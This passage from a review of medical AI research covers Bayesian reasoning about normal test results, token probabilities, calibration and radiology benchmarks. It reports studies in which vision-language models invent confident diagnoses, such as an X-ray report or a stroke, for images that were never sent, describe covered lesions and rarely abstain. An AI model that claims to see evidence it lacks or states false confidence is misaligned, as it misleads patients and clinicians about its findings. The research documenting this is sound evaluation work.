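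The imaginary disease in the fifth case affected one person in 1,000, and the test for it had 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 1,000 people, the test would detect the one who was ill and wrongly flag about 50 others, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease. GPT-4 answered 2%, while the practitioners' median answer was 95%. For a negative result, GPT-4 gave the correct answer of 0%, and the practitioners' median was 5%.

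GPT-4 could therefore do the calculation when the question included the figures. In the clinical cases it had to supply them itself, and it either chose poor ones or produced a plausible number without calculating it. A developer could give the arithmetic to a separate program. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a system in which a language model collects the patient's symptoms and a conventional program updates the probabilities. Most of the system's errors came from the language model, usually because it recorded a symptom that the patient did not have. Stronger language models made this error less often.

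### What tests of newer models cover

The most recent model in published repeats of the five cases appears to be o1-preview, which Brodeur and colleagues describe as superseded. Studies of later models test related skills. *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a points system for estimating a patient's risk of a blood clot in the lung. The model sorted all 384 possible patient profiles into low, intermediate and high probability. The study tested the model's estimates before a scan, but not how it would revise them after a normal scan.

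*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) compared how eleven models and eight clinicians sorted 30 invented patients into three classes of cardiovascular risk. Five models agreed with the reference answers at least as well as the clinicians did as a group. But several models placed a patient two classes away from the right one, which no clinician did. A model that misjudged a pre-test probability that badly would misread the scan that followed, even if it knew the scan's sensitivity exactly.

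Models may also tend towards the opposite mistake from the practitioners'. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a benchmark with contradictory evidence, found that nearly all models recognised healthy patients more reliably than ill ones, and interprets this as a tendency to favour "healthy" when unsure. The models may instead have missed subtle signs of disease, which would produce the same pattern. In either case, a normal scan would make such a model even more likely to answer "healthy", which it already does too often.

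A study presented 29 cases in stages to 21 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the diagnoses still possible. One of the researchers, Succi, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that this gap matters in real care. Such a list should include a disease that a normal scan has made less likely but not ruled out. But a model can leave a disease off for many reasons, and the study's overall scores do not show how often a normal test was the cause.

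### Why the probability of a word is not the probability of a disease

Instead of asking a model for an estimate, a hospital could try to read one from the model's token probabilities. Gao and colleagues tested this on records from 660 patients at a large American medical centre. Doctors had reviewed the charts and found that 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% an abnormal heart rhythm and 11% congestive heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a sentence and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat.

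They obtained a probability in three ways:

- They asked whether the patient had the disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and converted the model's scores for the two letters into probabilities.
- They asked the model how likely the disease was and used the percentage it stated.
- They trained a conventional classifier on the model's internal values, using patients whose diagnoses were known.

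For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of classifier directly on the patients' data. The letter probabilities and the stated percentages were no better than chance at separating patients with the disease from those without it, with average AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51 respectively.

The letter probabilities hardly varied, and every patient's estimate lay between 0.323 and 0.337. An estimate that stays near a third will be well calibrated for a disease that a third of patients have and poorly calibrated for a rarer one. Mistral's calibration errors followed this pattern, at 0.07 for sepsis, 0.18 for abnormal rhythms and 0.21 for heart failure. The low error for sepsis is therefore almost no evidence that the model recognised it.

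The stated percentages varied more, but they were unstable. Llama's calibration error for heart failure fell from 0.77 in the basic version to 0.01 when the description included the patient's sex. Sex can affect the risk of heart failure, but not enough to explain that change.

A token probability measures how likely a token is to come next, based on patterns the model learned from other text. A pre-test probability is the proportion of similar patients who have the disease. Nothing in ordinary training makes the two equal. Doctors write up unusual cases far more often than ordinary ones, so even a model that predicted medical writing perfectly would give unusual cases too much weight.

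Exam results can hide this difference. *Counting Clues* (2025) compared LLaMA 65B, an early open model, with a simple program that relies on how often terms occur together in a large body of text. On diagnostic questions in the style of the American licensing exam, the program scored 44.5% and the model 47.0%. A system can evidently answer nearly half of such questions correctly from word associations, without estimating how common a disease is among patients.

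The classifier that used the models' internal values did much better than either direct method, and for sepsis it almost matched the classifier trained on the patients' data. The internal values therefore contained useful information about the patients that was missing from the models' answers, as Yax and colleagues also found with exam questions. But the classifier learned from hundreds of confirmed diagnoses, so this does not show that the models could have produced the probabilities unaided. Both models are small or old by current standards, and they were given no description of the patients' symptoms. Gao's results are good evidence against reading a token probability as a disease probability, but weaker evidence about what probability a current reasoning model would state.

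Models can at least adjust to the setting a patient comes from. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the written histories and image descriptions from 322 radiology quiz cases. The correct diagnosis was among its three suggestions 64.9% of the time when the prompt gave no setting, 70.2% when the prompt described the cases as a quiz that favoured rare diseases, and 59.9% when the prompt placed the patient in a primary care clinic. In one case the correct answer was a rare growth, a glomus tumour of the breast, which Claude suggested when told about the quiz but not when told it was a primary care doctor.

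The fall in accuracy was reasonable, because rare diseases are less likely in primary care and the prompt had misinformed the model. Fukushima and colleagues suggest that the model may follow something like Bayes' theorem, the rule for calculating post-test probability from pre-test probability. The evidence shows only that Claude's answers moved in the right direction. The study collected no probabilities, so it can't show whether they moved by the right amount. The quiz prompt also told the model which kinds of disease to expect.

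### Choosing a scan and knowing its limits

Models have done well at choosing which scan to order. Applied Radiology's *AI Outperforms Clinicians in Imaging Decisions, Study Shows* (2025) reports on a study that compared four models with four clinicians and four radiologists on 120 scenarios. The models were ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model, which the article calls V3 in one place and R1 in another. The DeepSeek model chose correctly in 98.3% of the scenarios based on American College of Radiology guidelines. In more complicated cases, it outperformed the clinicians and matched junior and senior radiologists.

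Guidelines of this kind pair a clinical situation with a suitable scan, and a model can learn the pairs without learning how often each scan misses the disease. The comparison scored the choice of scan, but did not measure what the models would have concluded from a normal result, or whether they would have been less confident in ruling out the disease when the patient was at higher risk.

Brodeur and colleagues had o1-preview propose the next tests for 136 difficult published cases. Two doctors judged that it chose the correct test in 87.5% of them, made a helpful suggestion in another 11% and was unhelpful in 1.5%. The model could propose many tests at once, which made it easier to include the right one, but for one patient it listed twenty tests and omitted the blood ammonia measurement that the doctors had used.

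Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, asked models which clinical calculator to use for a given question. OpenAI's o1, the best of nine models, chose correctly on 66.0% of 100 questions, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. The gap is uncertain with so few questions, but it suggests that a model's skill at choosing scans does not necessarily extend to choosing a tool to estimate the patient's risk.

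### Direct tests of a normal result

The most direct test would give a model a normal result and check whether its answer still includes disease as a possibility. There is very little evidence of this kind, and no published study appears to have run such a test for a suspected scaphoid fracture, a breast lump with a normal mammogram or an eye assessed from a retinal photograph alone. Haupt and colleagues tested whether models could find fractures on wrist X-rays, not whether they knew that an X-ray can miss one.

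The breast case matters because a mammogram's sensitivity depends on breast density. *Clinical optoacoustic imaging combined with ultrasound for coregistered functional and anatomical mapping* cites a sensitivity of about 87% in women with mostly fatty breasts and 29% to 63% in women with denser ones. If the pre-test probability were 20% and the specificity 95%, a normal mammogram would lower the probability of cancer to about 3% at a sensitivity of 87%, but only to 12% at a sensitivity of 50%. The cited sensitivities come from screening, so they may not apply to a lump large enough to feel. Still, a good answer would take breast density into account and consider ultrasound. According to *Palpable breast lumps*, density does not impair ultrasound.

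*Performance of ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and DeepSeek-R1 in BI-RADS Category 4* comes fairly close to this subject. It tested whether the three models could grade suspicious lesions from written mammogram reports and predict which were cancer. But those reports all described a lesion, so the study did not include women with a lump and a normal report, whom a model might wrongly reassure.

A retinal photograph shows the surface at the back of the eye, including small bleeds and fatty deposits caused by diabetes. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image the layers beneath, where fluid can collect and threaten sight. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that, among 600 people with diabetes, adding OCT raised the number ophthalmologists would refer from 45 to 75. Referrals by a specialised AI system, which was not a language model, rose from 53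 to 85. Some of the extra referrals may have been unnecessary, but a normal photograph still leaves much uncertain.

Vision-language models have had trouble interpreting retinal photographs. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports an evaluation in which they detected glaucoma with close to random accuracy. One model reported signs of the disease in a picture of a cat's eye. Models also failed to abstain when unsure, but the evaluation did not test whether they knew what a retinal photograph cannot show.

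Developers can write the caution into a system's instructions. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) includes a rule for patients whose earlier genetic test was normal but whose newer data contain a suspicious variant. The system must report both findings, mention a possible false negative and recommend confirmation. The rule applies only when a second result contradicts the first, so it doesn't cover the cyclist, who has no second result.

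Researchers could easily test this directly by describing the same normal scan for patients at different levels of risk, asking the model for the probability of disease each time, and comparing its answers with the calculated probabilities. They would need to include low-risk patients, because otherwise a model that recommended an MRI after every normal X-ray would get a perfect score.

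## Whether models notice that an image is missing or shows too little

A model needs to know about the disease and the test to interpret a normal scan, but it needs no medical knowledge to notice that a scan is missing. If the cyclist's upload fails, or her picture cuts off the thumb side of her wrist, the only sound answer is that the model can't tell from the upload whether she has a break there. Missing and inadequate images are therefore the most direct test of self-assessment, because the researcher knows in advance that any diagnosis is unfounded, however skilled the model, and doesn't need a long record of right and wrong answers to show it. None-of-the-above questions are a less direct test, because a model needs medical knowledge to see that every listed option is wrong.

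### Images that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran this test at Stanford on models from 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays and skin lesions to birds and licence plates. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent each question through the models' developer interfaces (APIs), with no picture and no other instructions.

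GPT-5 judged the replies, counting one as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Without an image, GPT-5 wrote a formal chest X-ray report that found nothing acutely wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported small bleeds and fatty deposits in a retina, and Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of a brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

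When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%, meaning they became less likely to report that the image was missing. Newer versions of a model sometimes had a higher rate than older ones.

To find out which diagnoses a model invents, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image: a mole, a heart tracing (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The invented diseases included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

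The request may partly explain this bias towards disease. It stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", and people who ask about a picture of a mole usually have a reason to worry about it. The researchers measured the bias in only one model. GPT-5 invented a normal chest X-ray, which could do more harm than a false alarm if the patient's real X-ray showed a tumour.

### Scores that survive without the images

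The same researchers removed the images from six established benchmarks, three of them medical, and gave the questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

These scores are better evidence about the questions than about self-assessment. The instructions for the multiple-choice benchmarks required models to select exactly one answer, so a model that declined would have disobeyed them. Chance also inflates the share of accuracy that models keep without the images. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with the images and guesses at random without them would still score about 50%, or two thirds of its original accuracy.

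The table covers two of the medical benchmarks. MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level questions with clinical images. Questions in both have up to five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. The figures without images were calculated from the number of questions each model got right.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
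| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |

All three models did much better than chance without the images, so the wording of the questions or familiarity with the benchmark must have helped them. Naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's score further, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the benchmark from public copies. But the results do not fully support the study's claim that models always scored more points without the images than the images added. For Gemini 3 Pro, the images added 36.7 points on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM, in both cases more than it scored without them.

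Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This left 23% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1 answered 15.4% of those questions correctly when given the images. The method is severe because it also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, it would remove 49% of the questions. It also keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so we would expect the model to score below chance if it often repeated the same wrong answers with the image.

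A comparison of two prompts gives more direct evidence about self-assessment. GPT-5.1 received no image with either prompt. One prompt contained only the usual instructions, while the other added a sentence telling the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and give its reason. With the added sentence, GPT-5.1 was less accurate in most categories. On a general benchmark of 30 university subjects, it did worse with the added sentence in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

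Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but that when the image is missing without any mention, it behaves as if it had one and draws on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing. The change of wording could explain some of the difference, and they compared the two prompts on only one model. But the added sentence gave no new information, since the message plainly had no image attached. If GPT-5.1 had already taken the absence into account, the sentence should have made less difference.

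The researchers then trained a text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large public benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. The model was a small version of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters, released before the benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored all the multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays convincingly.

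The comparison favored the small model, which had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn which answers tend to be right. Its success shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without using an X-ray, but not that the other models answered without using the X-rays they were given.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Researchers can test whether a model uses an image by changing the image and keeping the question the same. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with eight open systems in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a conventional image classifier, RAD-DINO. Of the questions, 1,852 were about whether a named finding, such as pneumonia, was present.

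Each X-ray was replaced twice, first with one from another patient with the same answer and then with one from a patient with the opposite answer. In the first swap, for example, a pneumonia patient's X-ray was replaced with another pneumonia patient's. A system that reads the X-rays should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. The table shows how many of each system's originally correct answers changed.

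| System | Changed, same answer expected | Changed, opposite answer expected | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 17.7% | 59.5% | Uses the image |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | Uses the image |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | Uses the image |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.6% | 15.0% | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% | Ignores the image |

Lotfinia and colleagues classed a system as using the image if swapping in an image with the opposite answer changed reliably more of its answers than swapping in one with the same answer. LLaVA-Med, a medical model from 2024, answered yes to every question it answered, whatever the film showed. Mistral's answers changed about equally often after either swap, so the changes did not depend on the finding. Each system fell into the same group on a second set of 1,380 questions from another hospital.

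The four systems that counted as using the image met only a modest standard. When a film was replaced with one that called for the opposite answer, they still repeated 40% to 52% of their originally correct answers. They may also have responded to something other than the finding, because the replacement films differed in other ways, such as the presence of tubes and devices.

Ordinary accuracy did not show these differences. MedGemma 27B, one of the text-only systems, can take images but received none. It scored 55.3% across all 2,548 questions, including some about sentences in radiology reports, which was higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral scored with the X-rays. It strongly tended to answer yes, so it scored 91.8% on a block of 452 cases that all contained the finding. On questions that required the image, with yes and no cases weighted equally, the systems that used the image scored 5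 to 17 points higher than MedGemma.

Confidence followed the films more closely in the systems that used the image. The researchers took confidence from the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no". They used AUROC to measure how well the probability of "yes" separated films with a finding from films without it, comparing only films with the same question. The systems that used the image scored 0.66 to 0.76, Mistral scored 0.57, and LLaVA-Med scored 0.53. MedGemma 27B, which was given no film, scored exactly 0.5.

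Calibration, however, was poor in every group, even among models that used the image. The expected calibration error was 0.139 for RAD-DINO and between 0.254 and 0.505 for the language models. Gemma, the most accurate of the vision-language models, had a calibration error of 0.276 and an average confidence of 94% when it was wrong.

### Static, a cat and a black rectangle

In the same study, the researchers repeated the questions with the X-ray removed, replaced by a square of random grey static, or replaced by a photograph of a cat. The prompt still required a one-word answer, yes or no.

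Gemma 4 26B declined all 1,852 questions about findings when it had no image, so some models do recognise that an image is missing, even under pressure to answer. It declined 1,599 (86%) when shown the cat, usually replying, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". It declined only 840 (45%) when shown the static. Whenever it answered a question about the cat or the static, its answer was no.

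Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 also answered no whenever they answered a finding question about the cat or the static. "No pneumonia" is a clinical claim that a picture of a cat cannot support, even though such answers look cautious in a table of results. The conventional classifier, which had no means of declining, reported the finding for 84% of the questions about the cat.

Whether a model asks for an image can also depend on the type of question. Without any X-rays, MedGemma 27B declined 251 of 696 questions about whether a sentence from a report matched the X-ray, typically by asking to see it. But it answered all 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, nearly always with yes. Models also differed in whether they leaned towards disease. Gemini 3 Pro tended to invent illness when asked for a diagnosis, while several of the chest models defaulted to answering no.

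An X-ray with a black rectangle over the finding is more like a real image that shows too little. Lotfinia and colleagues used 452 X-rays that all contained the finding and covered the region that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three vision-language models that used the image. Covering an equal area elsewhere, usually the mirror position on the other side of the chest, changed 10% to 15%. Covering the marked region therefore had a larger effect, but most of the correct answers stayed the same.

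A model that still answers "yes" after a rectangle covers part of the film isn't always mistaken, because there can be evidence outside the rectangle. Two radiologists read 100 similarly masked films and were told to judge from what remained visible. One changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other 13.3%, and the three models fell between them. But the test allowed only yes or no, so when the rectangle hid all the evidence, neither a model nor a radiologist could give the right answer, which was that the film showed too little to tell.

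On average, the three models were less confident in answers that changed when the rectangle covered the evidence than in answers that stayed the same. For Qwen3-VL, the averages were 82.3% and 93.5%. This is partly expected, since a small change in the image can change an answer when the model was close to undecided. Even so, a clinic can't take high confidence as a sign that the model relied on the relevant part of the film.

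### Skin photographs with the lesion covered

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, counted how often a model declined to diagnose rather than how often its answer changed. They covered the lesion in 200 skin photographs and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, for a diagnosis. It abstained on 12% and diagnosed the other 88%, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. In one example, it justified the diagnosis by describing the lesion, which was covered.

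The model did the same with uncovered photographs, labelling nearly all cases of lupus as basal cell carcinoma. It identified the disease in only 16.7% of photographs from a set spanning 20 skin conditions. It may therefore have given its usual answer for covered lesions, largely regardless of what the picture showed.

Wang and colleagues then changed the prompt so that the model had to describe the lesion's location, type, border, colour and texture before choosing a diagnosis. Abstention on the covered photographs rose from 12% (24 photographs) to 72% (144). Neither prompt offered "cannot tell" as an option, which makes the rise more impressive and means that 12% may understate how often the model would abstain if given that option.

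This is probably because a model can name a disease from learned associations alone, but has to use the image to describe a lesion's border. The researchers measured how much of the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input, went to the image as it wrote. On ordinary skin photographs, this share rose from 2.85% to 3.98% when the model described the image first. They acknowledge that further controlled experiments are needed to establish that the model relied on the image.

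The model's direct answers left out information that was in the picture. Its vision encoder, the component that converts images into numbers, can match photographs to disease names by itself. On four sets of skin photographs, the encoder beat the complete model by an average of 10 percentage points. Yax and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's internal values and its answers, as did Gao and colleagues.

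All 200 photographs had a covered lesion, so the experiment does not measure how often the longer prompt would make the model refuse a usable picture. The model is unlikely to refuse every picture, because the same prompt raised diagnostic accuracy on ordinary photographs in all five sets tested. But on the set of 20 conditions, accuracy rose only to 24.8%, so the model could have needlessly refused many of those pictures.

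### From a missing file to a poor picture

Software can catch a missing image more reliably than a model can, because a program can check that the image has arrived before it sends the question. The companies may already do something similar in their ordinary chat interfaces, where Asadi and colleagues found that models reported missing images more often than they did through the APIs. But when the researchers added the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the message, models in the chat interfaces produced mirages at rates similar to those through the APIs. A hospital program that added such a line before confirming the upload would make a missing image harder to detect. An image can also go missing after the first program in a chain has checked it.

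The high mirage rates therefore overstate the danger to someone who uses a well-built app, but a check for missing files won't catch an image that shows the wrong thing. Gemma's results with the cat and the static suggest that a model can recognise a missing image and still fail to recognise a useless one. Both replacements were extreme, and the researchers used only one example of each. A black rectangle is also easy to spot, whereas a blurred photo of a mole or an X-ray taken at a bad angle still looks like a medical image and may contain part of the evidence.

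Research on degraded images has often measured accuracy. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work in which image artefacts alone made vision-language models less accurate on chest X-rays. They also cite an Italian study that replaced the images in medical questions with blank ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9%, while the accuracy of three other models fell by 2.4% to 8.5%. A fall in accuracy shows that a model's answers depended on the image, but not whether they included a warning that the image was unusable. The cyclist would need that warning if her photograph of the X-ray were too blurred to show the scaphoid.

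Developers can instead ask each question twice, with and without the image, and compare the answers. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for heart images that makes such comparisons and also checks different types of test against each other. The system produced no mirages, although its component models did when used alone, and it kept its diagnostic accuracy. But a model that uses the image may still give matching answers, since a normal film can confirm what it would have guessed. A blurred photograph can also change a model's answer and still be too poor to support it, so different answers don't prove that the image was adequate.

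## Whether confidence warns of errors, and whether stronger models do better

Most images that reach a model are usable. For these, clinics need the model's confidence to fall when its diagnosis is wrong, and they would like this warning to become more reliable as models improve. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

One side expects self-assessment to improve with accuracy, because a model that understands a case better should also be better at detecting gaps in its understanding. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gave early support to this view, finding that larger models give better calibrated estimates of their own correctness with the right prompt. GPT-5.5's clear lead over GPT-4.1 nano on MetaMedQA is also consistent with it. The other side holds that accuracy can improve without self-assessment improving, because training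 a model to find right answers doesn't necessarily teach it to recognise a question it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were hardly better at declining such questions, and that training models to reason made them worse at it.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "stronger", which can mean larger, newer, more accurate or trained to reason for longer. The evidence differs for each meaning.

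### Eight kinds of image

Fazla and colleagues tested the confidence of twelve vision-language models on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, 210 for each of eight types of imaging. Eleven were open models from the Qwen, LLaVA, Molmo and MedGemma families, and the twelfth was GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers measured uncertainty in eight ways, including the probability of the chosen letter, sample consistency and semantic entropy, but did not ask the models to state their confidence.

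Accuracy ranged from 33.9% for Molmo-7B to 47.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which also had the study's highest AUROC, 0.72, with the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. If the scores for right and wrong answers formed two bell curves of equal width, a clinic that accepted only the more confident half of this model's answers would raise accuracy from 47% to about 63%, but more than a third of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

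Letter probability was among the best methods for discrimination on 11 of the 12 models, though customers of the newest closed models mostly cannot use it. On the two medical models, both versions of MedGemma, it was among the worst calibrated methods, with an ECE above 0.5. Those two models were also the worst calibrated overall, so medical training had not made their confidence a better guide to their accuracy.

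The results by modality matter most for safety. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was most accurate on MRI (69.3%), where its uncertainty scores also had their best discrimination and calibration. Its next best results were on CT and X-ray, followed by magnified photographs of skin, and then retinal photographs and microscope images. It did worst on endoscopy (34.2%) and tissue slides (32.3%), where the ECE was around 0.40 and no method reached an AUROC of 0.60. The gap between MRI and tissue slides was wider than the gap between the best and worst methods on the whole set, so a hospital's choice of method matters less than the kind of image it sends. GPT-4.1 mini and LLaVA-v1.6-34B also had their best accuracy and uncertainty scores on MRI.

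Fazla and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is least informative where the model struggles, which is where a clinic would most need it. Some of this is unavoidable if the model was close to guessing, as on Haupt's wrist X-rays. With two to five options per question, an accuracy of 32% may not be far above chance. But an ECE of 0.40 means that the model's confidence scores did not reflect this low accuracy.

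The link between accuracy and discrimination is also less regular than these three models suggest. Fazla and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two across modalities for all 96 combinations of model and method. It was at least 0.5 in 74 of them and at least 0.7 in 43, but it was −0.50 for Molmo-7B with letter probability. Each correlation uses only eight points, one per modality, and the eight methods score the same model's answers, so the 96 results are far from independent.

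Models with similar accuracy can differ in how well their confidence warns of errors. MedGemma-27B and LLaVA-v1.6-34B were almost equally accurate, at 39.3% and 39.0%, but their best AUROCs were 0.56 and 0.67.

A hospital can use the modality results even where the model's confidence scores are useless. If it knows from its own records that a model is right on only a third of endoscopy images, it can refer all endoscopy images to a doctor.

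### Taking the right answer away

Next, Fazla and colleagues made two versions of the questions. In one, they added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer. In the other, they replaced the right answer with that option, which made it the correct choice.

Adding the option lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while replacing the right answer lowered it by 12.3 to 32.7 points. Molmo-7B almost never chose the new option and ended with an accuracy of 1.6%.

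GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost the least accuracy when the right answer was removed, but the most when it was still listed and "none" was only a distraction. Part of the stronger models' apparent advantage may therefore come from choosing "none" more often, whether or not it is right.

As errors increased, uncertainty barely changed for most combinations of model and method and fell for some, so it was not a reliable warning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 32.7 points, while its uncertainty, measured by letter probability on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 1.9 points. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.21 to 0.54.

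Sample consistency on the most accurate model seems at first to be an exception. When the right answer disappeared, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's uncertainty by this measure rose by 11.3 points and its ECE rose by only 0.025. But its uncertainty rose even more, by 18.3 points, when the researchers added the new option and kept the right answer. GPT-4.1 mini shows the problem more plainly:

| Change to the question | GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy | Its uncertainty by sample consistency |
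|---|---|---|
| "None" added, right answer kept | down 6.5 points | up 22.1 points |
| "None" replaces the right answer | down 12.3 points | up 0.4 points |

The model's answers varied much more between runs when the list had one more option, but hardly more when every diagnosis on the list was wrong. A clinic that treated this variation as a warning sign would have raised the alarm in the less dangerous of the two situations.

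More encouragingly, Fazla and colleagues also found that a model's uncertainty on the original questions somewhat predicted which of its correct answers would later turn wrong. With the extra option added, letter probability separated the answers that turned wrong from those that held with an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini. With the right answer removed, the figures fell to 0.65 and 0.63, and 12 of the 96 combinations did about as well as chance or worse.

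The two findings are compatible. A model may pick the right diagnosis because it recognises the disease or because it guessed well. A model that recognises the disease has a reason to reject the remaining options when the right one is removed, whereas a model that guessed can guess again. Low uncertainty on the original question would then be a sign of recognition, which would explain why it predicts a stable answer even though the model's uncertainty doesn't rise when the right answer is removed. The study didn't test this explanation.

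The signal has modest practical value for now. Fazla and colleagues say it is not strong or consistent enough to predict whether a particular answer will change. It could help people who evaluate models, since two models with the same score may differ in how many of their right answers stay right when the question changes slightly.

The benchmark also has faults that affect the models' scores. Some of its questions did not match their images or options, and others had images too poor to support an answer. The original questions had no option for refusing, but MedGemma-27B still refused outright more often than any other model. The LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo models never refused. Some of the refusals were probably sound, but they earned no credit because only a letter counted as an answer. Fazla and colleagues did not have clinicians check the questions, and they tested none of the leading models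 of 2026.

### Radiology's Last Exam

Results for newer models come from a series of tests at Ashoka University in India. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), tested radiologists and models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with a single diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%, o3 23%, Grok 4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%.

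The first version could not measure whether the models recognised gaps in their knowledge, because the prompt told them to output only a diagnosis and explicitly ruled out statements of uncertainty.

Accuracy then rose quickly. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in November that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51% on the same 50 cases. Three further runs through the developer interface scored 59%, 52% and 60%. The model's lead over trainees is less certain than its improvement over GPT-5, because the gap between 51% and the trainees' 45% is equivalent to only three cases, and the trainees' confidence interval extended to 52%.

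RadLE 2.0 followed in July 2026, testing 16 models on 200 cases and this time measuring how well they judged their own answers. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A right answer at high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer at high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

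Claude Fable 5 did not lead on every measure. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, almost level with the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led an index of readiness for handover, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers itself and how well it passes on the uncertain ones. If self-assessment followed accuracy, one model would probably have led all three measures. The split suggests that the abilities differ but doesn't prove it, because the three leaders may have been close together and 200 cases leave room for chance.

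The evidence is clearer for the weaker models. Open models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The research team found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Under a rule with equal gains and losses, declining cases raises the score only if answering them would have lost more points than it gained. These models must therefore have staked points on many answers that were more likely wrong than right.

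### What the score rewards

Models that behave very differently can get the same total of 758. The maximum of 2,000 over 200 cases implies a top stake of 10 points per case. A model that answered every case at top confidence would score about 760 if it got 138 right and 62 wrong. A model that got 76 right at top confidence and declined the other 124 would score the same. The first would give 62 patients a confident wrong diagnosis and the second would give none, so studies need to report the number of wrong answers along with the score.

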